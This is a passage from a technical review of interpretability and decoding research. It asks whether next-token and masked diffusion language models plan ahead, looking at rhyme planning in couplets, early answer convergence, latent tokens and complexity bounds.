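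A sparse autoencoder feature in the same model, number 5862 in layer 20, is active on words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also regularly active on the newline after the first line, but not on the newline after the second, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. Maar and colleagues confirmed that the feature's direction can control the rhyme. They took a first line ending in "weep", subtracted the direction of an "-eep" feature at the newline and added that of the "-ight" feature. The model then ended its line on an "-ight" word in 832 of 1,000 attempts. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on the newline, and steering Llama there has little effect.

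These results concern the sound of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues had less success steering between "night" and "light", which share a rhyme sound. On the prompt they report, they could change the probability of a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. In Haiku, by contrast, the features at the newline distinguished "rabbit" from "habit".

### A rhyme without much preparation

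In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to study five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. They looked for forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

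Their simplest task requires preparing only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the largest model, features for the coming noun were active at "is", and switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. On a related task, small models could work out that one dog was left but didn't prepare for it when choosing the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". Maar and colleagues found a comparable effect in all 23 of their models, where steering the answer to a question from "eye" towards "heart" also shifted the article from "an" towards "a".

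The models prepared much less for a rhyme across a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen had each model write a second line for 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. They drew attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the model's second line ends "where the shadows laid". At the start of the second line, the graph contains little related to the rhyme. Later in the line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. This brings over features for the sound "-ayed", which raise the probability of "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the line-ending features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual.

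Researchers tested forward planning by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of the original rhyme's features by −3 and those of a different couplet's rhyme features by 7. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a fair result because these models often fail to rhyme even without the intervention.

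Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen measured how many opening tokens the steered line shared with the original. In the two largest models, steering made the lines diverge earlier than ordinary random sampling did. But the new wording did not help the model reach the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme, it succeeded about equally often with either. They conclude that these models plan forward when writing couplets, but show no strong backward planning.

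This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 and found that steered lines do lead to the new rhyme. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only the steered line's wording could suggest a rhyme, and even slight preparation would raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word. The steering already supplied the new rhyme, so it could easily have masked a small contribution from the wording.

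Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also used such features to steer the models in simple children's stories that gave no reason to use those words. Sometimes the models wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even for a model with 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding text to it.

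### Which position does the model use?

Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme word at the newline using probes. They used activation patching to find out whether models rely on that information. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair differing by one word. In one pair, the first line ends in either "fright" or "fear", and both prompts then begin the second line with "and hoped that". They ran the "fear" prompt, copied its hidden states at one position into the "fright" run, and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". After a successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at that position, across 100 completions per model.

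| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the newline had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the ten smaller models not shown in the table, it switched the rhyme in at most 7% of completions.

Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its early layers, a patch at the last word switches the rhyme and a patch at the newline does not. Around layer 30 of 62 this reverses, and the newline patch has its greatest effect, 63%, at layer 33. By then the model has copied the rhyme information to the newline, so changing it at the last word no longer affects the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they let the "fear" information reach the newline through only those heads, the rhyme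 switched in 57% of completions, nearly as often as when they replaced the whole state. Using random sets of heads instead had no effect.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme word can be decoded at the newline, but the models don't causally use that information. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they followed up a story experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which probes could predict which animal a model would introduce. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of one story prompt with that of a prompt that led to a different animal. The second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. Earlier positions might still have held the information, but the state that probes could predict the animal from had little effect on which animal the model introduced.

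The steering results of Maar and colleagues agree with the patching results where the two overlap. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test the latter. Even so, Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the newline alone or to the last word alone. It failed only when they blocked both.

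Ma and Rui's patch shows that the model has moved the rhyme constraint to the newline before writing the line, but this does not by itself show that the model has chosen a word. The patch would have produced the same result if the newline held only the sound of "fear" and the model picked "appear" much later. Moving the constraint is a form of preparation, but it is less than holding particular candidates such as "rabbit" and "habit".

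### Why an effect at the last token proves little

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the Claude study's position experiment on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public cross-layer transcoders. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped at "And found a hidden passage", just before a word that should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and injected a feature for "around", at one position at a time.

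In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 48 in 100, but only when the intervention was at the final token of the prompt. Intervening at the newlines had no effect. Jacopin ran seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In each, the intervention worked at only one position, which was the final token in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. The injected word became likely enough to change what the model would write in only two of the seven.

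A graph of these results has a single spike, like the one for Haiku, but at the final token. The model computes its next-token prediction from the hidden state there, so adding a direction that favours "around" immediately shifts the prediction towards that word. This would happen even if the model had planned nothing and was choosing its rhyme at that moment. It could also happen if the model had planned a different word and the push were strong enough. The result therefore isn't evidence of planning. Jacopin's control experiment supports this reading. Randomly chosen features also mostly had their greatest effect at the final token, each raising the probability of its own favoured word, though by far less.

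Those prompts also left the model nothing to plan, because they stopped one word before the rhyme. To get closer to the original design, Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline before the fourth line, intervened there and let the model write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still ends on the poem's original rhyme. The newline was now the final token of the prompt, so the intervention again affected only the next word.

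A simple count of rhymes would have been misleading. The number of lines ending in a word from the "around" rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines also began with "around", and a model that has just written a word may well repeat it or rhyme with it. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 to 4.

Perhaps these transcoders lacked the features that hold a plan. Jacopin tested this by patching the whole hidden state, which needs no transcoder. The poems in each pair were identical up to the fourth line except for the last word of the third. Jacopin copied the hidden state at the newline from one poem to the other, at every layer, and Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. Chance could account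 for that difference (p = 0.12).

Without the patch, Gemma 2 2B found the correct rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines, which limits how large the effect could have been. If the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, we might have expected about 350 lines to switch, but only 11 did. The newline states differed between the poems, so they contained some information about the word that ended the third line, but the model made almost no use of it for the rhyme.

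But the patch left the last word of the third line in place, where every later position could attend to it, and Ma and Rui's results suggest that most models take the rhyme from that word. Jacopin's experiment is therefore good evidence against a plan at the newline in this model, but it doesn't show how early the model picks its rhyme word using information from elsewhere. Jacopin describes improvisation as the simplest explanation, not a finding.

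### What could explain the disagreement

Model size accounts for part of the difference between these findings. In Qwen3, control over the rhyme from the end of the first line improved with scale, and in Gemma-3 the newline began to affect the rhyme somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Jacopin's models are all smaller than any open model known to show a strong newline effect. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, though Anthropic has not published its size.

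Yet size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Some feature of the Gemma models' architecture or training probably matters, but nobody has identified it. Tokenization is one candidate, though it doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Ma and Rui's first lines end in a comma, which Qwen and Llama merge with the newline into one token while Gemma keeps the two separate. But Maar and colleagues found the same difference between families with prompts such as the "reddish brick" line, which doesn't end in a comma.

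The transcoders also differ in size. Lindsey and colleagues had 30 million features, whereas Jacopin's transcoders ranged from 16,000 features per layer to 2.5 million in total. A narrow transcoder may have a feature for a rhyme sound but none for "rabbit". The choice of feature matters too. In one small Qwen3 model, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with another that also promoted the target rhyme, and the increase in the target word's probability went from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the probability was still only 0.009. A failure to steer a model through a transcoder may therefore be due to the transcoder. This can't explain the negative patching results, because patching doesn't use a transcoder.

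How the researchers found their features may matter even more than how many they had. Lindsey and colleagues started from the finished rhyme and traced its causes backwards, which favours features that contributed to it from a distance. Jacopin had no tools for doing that with the open transcoders, and instead searched for features whose output points directly at rhyming words. Such features are likely to make the model produce a word as soon as they are active, as happened when "around" moved to the start of the line. Features that represent a rabbit without immediately promoting the word "rabbit" could behave quite differently at a newline.

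The main gap in the Claude study, as Maar and colleagues point out, is that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse what is active at the last word of the first line. Their intervention had no effect at that position, but it used features they had found at newlines. Haiku might also keep the sound of "grab it" there and return to it later, as the open models do. Patching the whole state at the last word and then at the newline, as Ma and Rui did, would show how much each position contributes, but only Anthropic can run that experiment on Haiku.

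Whether models choose a rhyme in advance also depends on whether "rhyme" means a sound or a word. A next-token model has read the required sound before the second line begins, and all the larger open models can use it when they need it. There is little evidence that they have also picked a word by then. In the most closely studied couplets, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-14B seem to prepare for the ending only in the last few words, while Gemma 3 27B shows some sign of choosing a word earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model in which researchers have found specific candidate words at the newline and shown that these words shape the next line, and they found such words in only about half of the poems.

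## What does a diffusion model already predict for positions it has not filled?

A masked diffusion model outputs a probability distribution for each unfilled position, and together these distributions forecast the text still to come. Its normal output therefore shows which word it currently predicts for the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, needed a transcoder to find "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote it.

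### The forecast on an empty canvas

A diffusion model's first predictions for unfilled positions are mostly poor. In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaDA whether brain cells can move, gave it 128 unfilled positions and looked at the three most likely tokens for each. The predictions were fairly definite close to the question but collapsed into the most frequent tokens overall further away. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) reports the same for 400 prompts, ranging from simple questions to nonsense. The average probability of the top token fell steeply over the first 15 positions, and the predictions far from any filled token were often repeated commas or other very common tokens.

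This need not be a failure of the model, because position 60 could hold almost any word of the answer, depending on what fills the first 59. A correct prediction averages over those possibilities, which favours words that are common everywhere. LLaDA could already encode the answer "Peru" and still give "Peru" a low probability at every position, because the word could go in any of them.

### Answers that appear early

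The model's predictions for unfilled positions improve as it fills in others. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied what they call early answer convergence, measuring how soon these predictions contain the right answer. They ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and recorded the first pass on which the most likely tokens in the answer region matched the correct answer. On GSM8K, the answer region is whatever follows the separator between the reasoning and the result. On MMLU, it is the single position for the letter of the chosen option.

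Some runs also started with a suffix prompt, "Answer:", near the end of the canvas, followed by unfilled positions for the result. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems for which the right answer had appeared after a quarter and after half of the passes.

| Decoding rule | Block size | Suffix prompt | By 25% of passes | By 50% of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based | 32 | no | 7.9% | 24.2% |
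| Confidence-based | 32 | yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 256 | no | 88.5% | 97.2% |

On MMLU, the highest share at the halfway point was 99%.

These figures include only questions that LLaDA eventually got right, so they aren't accuracies. The questions included for random order were probably easier, since it got fewer right in another comparison, with 63.8% accuracy against 71.3% for confidence-based order. The figures also count the first time a prediction matches the correct answer, even if it changes afterwards. On a question with four options, a prediction that keeps changing between letters will soon match by chance, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks.

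The block size changed along with the decoding rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the difference between 24.2% and 97.2%. Halfway through decoding with blocks of 32, LLaDA has filled only the first half of the canvas. With random order over a single block, it has by then filled positions throughout the canvas, probably including much of the reasoning just before the answer, which gives it far more information for predicting the answer. Some of the 24.2% may also be short solutions whose answer was already filled in.

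Adding the suffix prompt "Answer:" raised the share at a quarter of the passes from 7.9% to 59.7%, even though the prompt contains no information about the problem and only fixes where the result will go and what form it will take. In many of the runs without it, LLaDA could probably have worked out the number by then but had no definite place to put it.

In one example, the model must find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two blue bolts and half that much white. About halfway through the passes, the canvas already had 3 as the final answer, while the positions for the step 2/2 = 1 were still unfilled. Li and colleagues found that predictions for the answer changed far less than predictions for the reasoning, which often changed before the program committed them. When the final answer was wrong, its last change usually came in the final fifth of the passes.

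### When predictions settle

Li and colleagues built Prophet, a program that saves time by committing the model's forecast early when it is likely to be right. After each pass, it measures the gap between the scores of the top two tokens at each position and averages it over the answer region. Once the average is large enough, it fills all remaining positions with their most likely tokens. With Prophet, LLaDA needed about 160 passes on GSM8K instead of 256 and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. The saving was largest on Sudoku, where Prophet cut Dream's passes by a factor of 3.4, and smallest on HumanEval, where it cut LLaDA's by a factor of 1.2.

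Others got worse results with Prophet. Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) found in *Just on Time* that it lowered Dream's GSM8K accuracy from 81.1% to 68.6%. They used lower thresholds than Li and colleagues list for GSM8K, so Prophet stopped sooner, which may explain part of the loss. In *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried Prophet on tasks with no short answer. With the instruction-tuned Dream, scores fell from 24.4 to 2.8 for news summaries and from 55.8 to 20.2 for English–French translation. They attribute the drops to the small region that Prophet monitors, since the model can be confident there while the rest of the text is unresolved. Li and colleagues recommend Prophet only for tasks with an identifiable answer.

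Mohamed and colleagues' method averages confidence over the whole response. It made instruction-tuned models 3.8 to 4 times faster with almost no loss of quality. With cautious settings, it made base models, which have no instruction tuning, at most 1.14 times faster. They attribute the difference to entropy, which falls faster during generation in the instruction-tuned Dream. Even in that model, entropy starts higher and initially falls more slowly on mathematical questions than on translation or MMLU. So both the training and the task affect how early a forecast becomes reliable.

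Kohut and colleagues decide separately for each position. They commit a token when its probability is at least τ times that of the runner-up, with a lower τ near filled positions, and they calculate how often such a decision should turn out to be premature. At a ratio of τ, the runner-up has a share of 1/(1 + τ) of the probability that the two tokens hold between them. If the model's probabilities are correct, later context is as likely to move this share up as down, on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. It overtakes the leader only if it reaches one half, so

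P(the runner-up ever overtakes) ≤ [1/(1 + τ)] / (1/2) = 2/(1 + τ)

The bound, which assumes that one of the two tokens is right, is 2.2% for τ = 90 and 18% for τ = 10. On GSM8K, with the same τ at every position, Dream scored 61.9% at τ = 10 and 78.8% at τ = 90, compared with 81.1% for full decoding. A ten-to-one lead is therefore not reliable enough when a solution has many tokens and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. At τ = 90, 87.4% of final answers in a sample of 500 problems agreed with full decoding. The remaining errors were often single tokens at a key step in the reasoning, such as "× 2" where "/2" was right. The model had assigned these tokens high probability, and full decoding produced the same kinds of error.

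Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, tested which words settle first by masking 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and having LLaDA's base model restore them in 32 passes. Lu counted a prediction as settled at the pass after which it never changed again. This is stricter than counting the first match or, as *CAI-DLLM* (2026) does, requiring three passes in a row without a change. Numbers settled first, after 3.4 passes on average, then nouns (4.1) and verbs (4.5), with function words and punctuation last (4.9 and 5.0). All of these averages are early in the 32 passes because most of the passage was visible from the start. The later settling of punctuation also suggests why the commas in a first forecast are so uninformative.

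A prediction could settle early and still be wrong. In one run, 62% of the predictions that never changed from the first pass were correct, compared with 31% of those that settled in passes 5 to 9 and 49% of those that settled later. Linear probes on the hidden states at masked positions identified a word's part of speech about 60% of the time and the exact word only about 15% of the time. The gap is partly due to a third of the test words never occurring in the probe's training data, but Lu found that part of speech was identified more accurately than the exact word at every pass.

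### Features at unfilled positions

The output distribution shows which tokens the model expects, but not how it represents them. To study these representations, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA and Dream. They masked a random share of each training text, ran the model once and collected hidden states at six layers. They trained one set of autoencoders only on masked positions and another only on visible ones, each with about 16,000 features. The distinction matters because every masked position starts from the same input, the mask symbol, so any difference between the hidden states at two masked positions must come from their places in the text and from the other tokens.

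They then had Dream answer 800 GSM8K questions, committing one token per pass for 128 passes, and tracked which features were active at each position. For each pair of consecutive passes, they calculated the overlap between the sets of strongest features, A and B, as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and checked whether the single strongest feature stayed the same.

The strongest feature was largely stable from one pass to the next, before and after the position was filled, whether the decoding order was random or based on confidence. Wider sets of features were less stable. With confidence-based decoding, the features at unfilled positions changed more in the early passes and then settled quickly. In the deep layers, they kept changing after the token was final, presumably because later tokens supplied new context.

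This stability is weak evidence that the model has already chosen a word. Only one token on the canvas changes between passes, so we would expect most hidden states to change little. Even if the strongest feature had a 98% chance of staying the same at each pass, it would have only a 27% chance of staying the same through 64 passes (0.98^64). A stable feature may also represent something as broad as "a number goes here". Stable representations can evidently accompany bad forecasts, since random order produced the least change in the wider sets but solved only 8% of the problems, compared with 56% and 59% for the two confidence-based orders.

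### Separate predictions are not a joint choice

Even a perfect forecast has a limit, because a program that fills several positions in the same pass draws their tokens independently, as with Lima and Quito earlier. In effect, it multiplies the separate distributions:

p(x_1, …, x_n | canvas) ≈ p(x_1 | canvas) · … · p(x_n | canvas)

*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out that predicting each position separately ignores any correlation between the tokens. Suppose the canvas reads "His hunger was a □ □" and only two endings are possible, "starving rabbit" and "powerful habit", each with a probability of 50%. The endings come from the Claude couplet, but the probabilities are invented. The correct forecast is 50% "starving" and 50% "powerful" for the first slot, and 50% "rabbit" and 50% "habit" for the second.

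| Ending | True probability | Probability if both slots are filled at once |
|---|---|---|
| starving rabbit | 50% | 25% |
| powerful habit | 50% | 25% |
| starving habit | 0% | 25% |
| powerful rabbit | 0% | 25% |

Half of the completed lines are mismatched. In the true distribution, one word determines the other, so the slots share one bit of mutual information, compared with zero in the product of the separate predictions. More training of the same kind would not help, because the loss scores each position separately and 50–50 is already the best prediction for both. The forecast would be the same if all four endings were equally likely, so it does not show which words belong together.

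Taking the most likely token in each slot doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the possible endings are "starving rabbit" (40%), "powerful habit" (30%) and "lifelong habit" (30%). The most likely token is "starving" in the first slot (40%) and "habit" in the second (60%). Together they form "starving habit", which has a probability of zero.

The problem shrinks as the predictions become more certain. If the top token at each of ten positions has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is at least 90%, regardless of how the tokens depend on one another. A single-token answer avoids the problem. This may be part of why committing to the predicted tokens early works better for a short answer than for a translation.

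A diffusion model's predictions for unfilled positions can specify a particular text if they are confident, but otherwise they only list the words each position might hold. In the couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" both remain possible until the program samples "rabbit" and commits it. The next pass can then give "starving" a probability close to 100%. The network had already learned which words go together, but this affects the line only once one of them is filled in.

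Having two candidates at once doesn't rule out a plan, since Haiku also had two at the newline, and suppressing one changed the words before the rhyme. In LLaDA, a prediction for one position can influence another only through the hidden states within a single pass. The early 3 in the robe problem shows that the model could reach the result before writing out the calculation. To call it a plan, we would also need evidence that the prediction affected the calculation the model then wrote.

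## Does a diffusion model use its predictions for unfilled positions?

A model's prediction for the last word of a line could influence, through attention, the word it commits near the start, even if the program immediately discards that prediction. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) tested whether this influence matters by training models in which it can't occur.

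Suppose that on pass t the network makes predictions for a set of positions P_t, and the program fills one of them, π_t. He and colleagues define the latent tokens as the rest:

Z_t = P_t \ {π_t}

They also require that the computation at these positions can affect the prediction at π_t. In standard masked diffusion with one token per pass, every unfilled position except π_t is a latent token.

At one layer, an unfilled position gathers information from the filled tokens, and at the next layer, the position about to be filled can attend to the result. *DPad* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the unfilled positions to a scratchpad that the network writes on at one layer and reads at the next.

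### Cutting attention between unfilled positions

He et al. compared three attention patterns. In the table, the canvas is "Lima □ □ capital □ Peru", and the model is about to fill position 2.

| Model | Position i may attend to position j if | What position 2 can use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | always | The three words, and the hidden states at positions 3 and 5 |
| Semi-independent | j is filled, or j = i | The three words |
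| Semi-causal | j is filled, or both are unfilled and j is not behind i in a queue | The three words, and any unfilled positions ahead of it in the queue |

In the semi-causal model, the queue is normally the planned decoding order. The next position to be filled is first in the queue and cannot attend to any other unfilled position. Every token keeps the position encoding of its true place in the text, so the queue only determines which positions can attend to which.

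An unfilled position contains only the mask symbol, so hiding it removes no information about the text's words. A perfect predictor would give position 2 the same probabilities under all three patterns, because those probabilities depend only on "Lima", "capital", "Peru" and the layout of the canvas. If a real model does worse when it can't attend to the other unfilled positions, it has probably lost useful computation.

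Sudoku shows why that computation could help. Suppose two empty cells in a row can each hold only 3 or 7, and a third can hold 3, 7 or 9. The first two will use up the 3 and the 7, so the third must be 9. The correct forecast for each of the first two may be 50–50, too uncertain to fill in either cell, but together the two forecasts determine the third. A semi-independent model can't read those forecasts from the first two cells, so it has to work out the 9 some other way.

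He and colleagues trained a standard and a semi-independent model from scratch for each of three tasks. The tasks were 9 × 9 Sudoku, Zebra puzzles (working out from clues which attributes belong to which house) and Countdown (combining five numbers arithmetically to reach a target). The models had between 6 and 22 million parameters and committed one token per pass. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved.

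| Decoding order | Model | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based | Standard | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |
| Confidence-based | Semi-independent | 68.1 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| Random | Standard | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Random | Semi-independent | 4.1 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

With confidence-based decoding, a model that makes worse predictions may also fill positions in a worse order. Decoding in random order removes that disadvantage, and the standard model still solved two to three times as many problems. Attending to other unfilled positions therefore improves the predictions themselves as well as the choice of which position to fill.

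Training a separate model for each attention pattern has an advantage over cutting attention in a finished model. A finished model may fail just because it was trained to rely on the missing connections. The semi-independent models were trained without those connections and could have learned another method, but they didn't learn one that worked as well. But the experiment compares different small networks, so it doesn't show what a fixed model of LLaDA's size does. A larger network might do more of the computation at the position it is about to fill.

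### Varying the number of latent tokens

The semi-causal model allows a test closer to an intervention, because the number of latent tokens can be changed without retraining. He et al. moved n randomly chosen unfilled positions ahead of the target in the queue, ran the network and committed only the target. At n = 0, the model can use only the filled tokens to predict the target, and as n grows, it can also use more of the unfilled positions.

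Accuracy on the puzzles rose with n in most settings. The main exception was a model trained on Sudoku puzzles, which gained little from extra latent tokens. A model trained to generate complete Sudoku boards did gain from them, even on the same puzzles. He and colleagues suspect that the training data accounts for the difference, but they don't explain how.

For ordinary language, He and colleagues used an existing model from *Esoteric Language Models* (Sahoo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the semi-causal pattern. The model had been trained on web pages and generated texts of 1,024 tokens. He and colleagues measured generative perplexity, which is how hard the generated text is for another language model to predict. A perplexity of 40 means that the other model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

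Adding latent tokens lowered the perplexity from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.48 for a standard masked diffusion model. The decoding order was random and the weights stayed the same, so neither a better choice of order nor training can explain the improvement.

The remaining gap probably arises because Sahoo and colleagues also prevent each filled token from attending to tokens committed after it. This lets the program cache the filled tokens' keys and values, which cuts generation time from 752 seconds to 33, but *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the restriction itself weakens the model. The full difference between 36.48 and the 48.86 that Sahoo and colleagues originally reported therefore overstates the effect of removing latent tokens. The fall from 48 to 40 is better evidence, although generative perplexity is a crude measure that can reward bland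 or repetitive text.

Hiding a latent token removes everything the network computes at that position. Lindsey and colleagues replaced one prediction with another when they suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku and injected "green", but He and colleagues did not test a replacement of this kind. The results from He and colleagues show that computation at unfilled positions affects the model's output, but not that expecting a particular word at the end of a line changes the words before it.

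### Latent tokens in left-to-right generation

Next-token models can also learn to predict several tokens ahead. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave a model several output heads on top of one shared network. At each position in the training text, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. The additional losses directly reward hidden states that contain information about later tokens. On two programming tests, their 13-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a comparable next-token model, with gains of 12% on HumanEval and 17% on MBPP.

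In that design, the heads are independent, so the next-token prediction can't draw on what the other heads have computed. He and colleagues' version, AR-MTP, makes this possible by giving the later tokens positions of their own. In training, it hides everything from a randomly chosen position t onwards and predicts all the hidden tokens together:

Loss = −Σ_t E [ Σ_(ℓ ≥ t) log p(x_ℓ | x_<t, masks from t onwards) ]

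Keeping only the term ℓ = t would give the ordinary next-token loss. When generating, AR-MTP works like a masked diffusion model that always commits a token at the leftmost unfilled position.

The next table adds a fourth task, generating a valid Sudoku board from nothing. The figures are again percentages.

| Model | Decoding order | New Sudoku boards | Sudoku puzzles | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
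| Next-token model | Left to right | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| AR-MTP | Left to right | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Standard diffusion | Random | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Standard diffusion | Confidence-based | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

The next-token model and AR-MTP both write left to right, yet AR-MTP solves nearly ten times as many Sudoku puzzles, so writing order is not the only reason next-token models do badly on these tasks. AR-MTP also beats diffusion with random order on three of the four tasks, possibly because it trains only on the kind of gap pattern that occurs when it generates, whereas a standard diffusion model trains on every pattern.

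Choosing the order brings a separate benefit. The semi-independent model, which has no latent tokens, solved 68.1% of Sudoku puzzles when it could start with the easiest cells, more than AR-MTP solved with latent tokens but a fixed order. So predicting later tokens jointly and choosing where to write next each help without the other, and diffusion with confidence-based order, which combines them, did best on every task.

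However, AR-MTP differs from an ordinary next-token model because its attention is bidirectional. The tokens already written attend to the unfilled positions and to each other in both directions, so their hidden states can change on every pass and can't simply be kept in a KV cache. The comparison therefore changes the attention pattern, the amount of computation and the training targets all at once.

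He and colleagues separated some of these factors with a harder task, generating Sudoku boards of 36 × 36 cells. No model could reliably produce a valid board, so they scored each board by how many numbers were missing from its rows, columns and blocks. They trained versions of AR-MTP that predicted different numbers of positions at a time. The boards improved steadily as the number of positions grew, and at 128 they were nearly as good as those from standard diffusion.

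A control model had the same bidirectional attention and extra positions, but it was trained to predict only the next token. Its boards got worse as the window grew, so neither the extra positions nor bidirectional attention alone explains the improvement. The extra positions helped only when the model had learned to predict the tokens that belonged there. An ordinary next-token model did better than AR-MTP with a window of 8. He and colleagues attribute this to more efficient training, since the next-token model learns from every position in a text at once.

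A wider window also gives the model more targets to learn from, which might improve the shared weights even if the next token never attended to the extra positions, as presumably happens for Gloeckle and colleagues. In diffusion, the semi-independent models also learned to predict every hidden token but still did worse than the standard models, so the extra targets don't explain the difference. For left-to-right generation, He and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is less clear how much of AR-MTP's gain comes from using the predictions during generation.

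### What extra positions make it possible to compute

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses what unfilled positions could contribute in principle by comparing diffusion models with padded looped transformers. Padding adds blank symbols to a transformer's input, which gives it more places to compute in parallel. Looping applies the same layers repeatedly, which allows longer chains of calculation. In a diffusion model, the unfilled positions act as padding and each pass acts as a loop.

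Let MDM[T, P] be the set of problems that an idealised diffusion model can solve in T passes with P output positions, and let PLT[T, P] be the same for a padded looped transformer with T loops and P padding symbols. For an input of length N and hidden states of D numbers, Svete and Sabharwal prove that

MDM[T, P] ⊆ PLT[T, P]

PLT[T, P] ⊆ MDM[T, (N + P) · D]

The two kinds of model can thus solve the same problems in the same number of rounds, but the diffusion model may need more positions. A looped transformer passes its full hidden states to the next loop, while a diffusion model passes on only the tokens on its canvas, so it can need about D positions to write out one hidden state. In this setting D grows only with the logarithm of N, so the increase is modest.

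Within a single pass, unfilled positions let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't let it do a longer series of calculations in which each depends on the last. Svete and Sabharwal show that a model with a fixed number of passes can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth, if the canvas grows at most polynomially in N. Parity, the odd-or-even task that Xu and colleagues gave their models, is outside this class. Latent tokens can help a model consider many Sudoku cells at once, but for long enough inputs they can't replace intermediate steps.

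A diffusion model can solve more problems with more passes. Suppose a problem lists 1,024 shuffles of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. The model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs and write down the 512 results, then combine those into 256, and so on, reaching the answer after 10 passes. About log N passes are enough for any regular language, which is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. If the number of passes can grow as any fixed power of log N, the model can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly.

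Assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), a next-token model that writes out its reasoning one token at a time can't generally solve the cup problem in so few steps. It needs a number of steps proportional to N. For some other problems, such as linear programming, computer scientists believe no comparable shortcut exists. Step-by-step reasoning is likely more efficient for these problems, especially because a next-token model can cache its earlier work.

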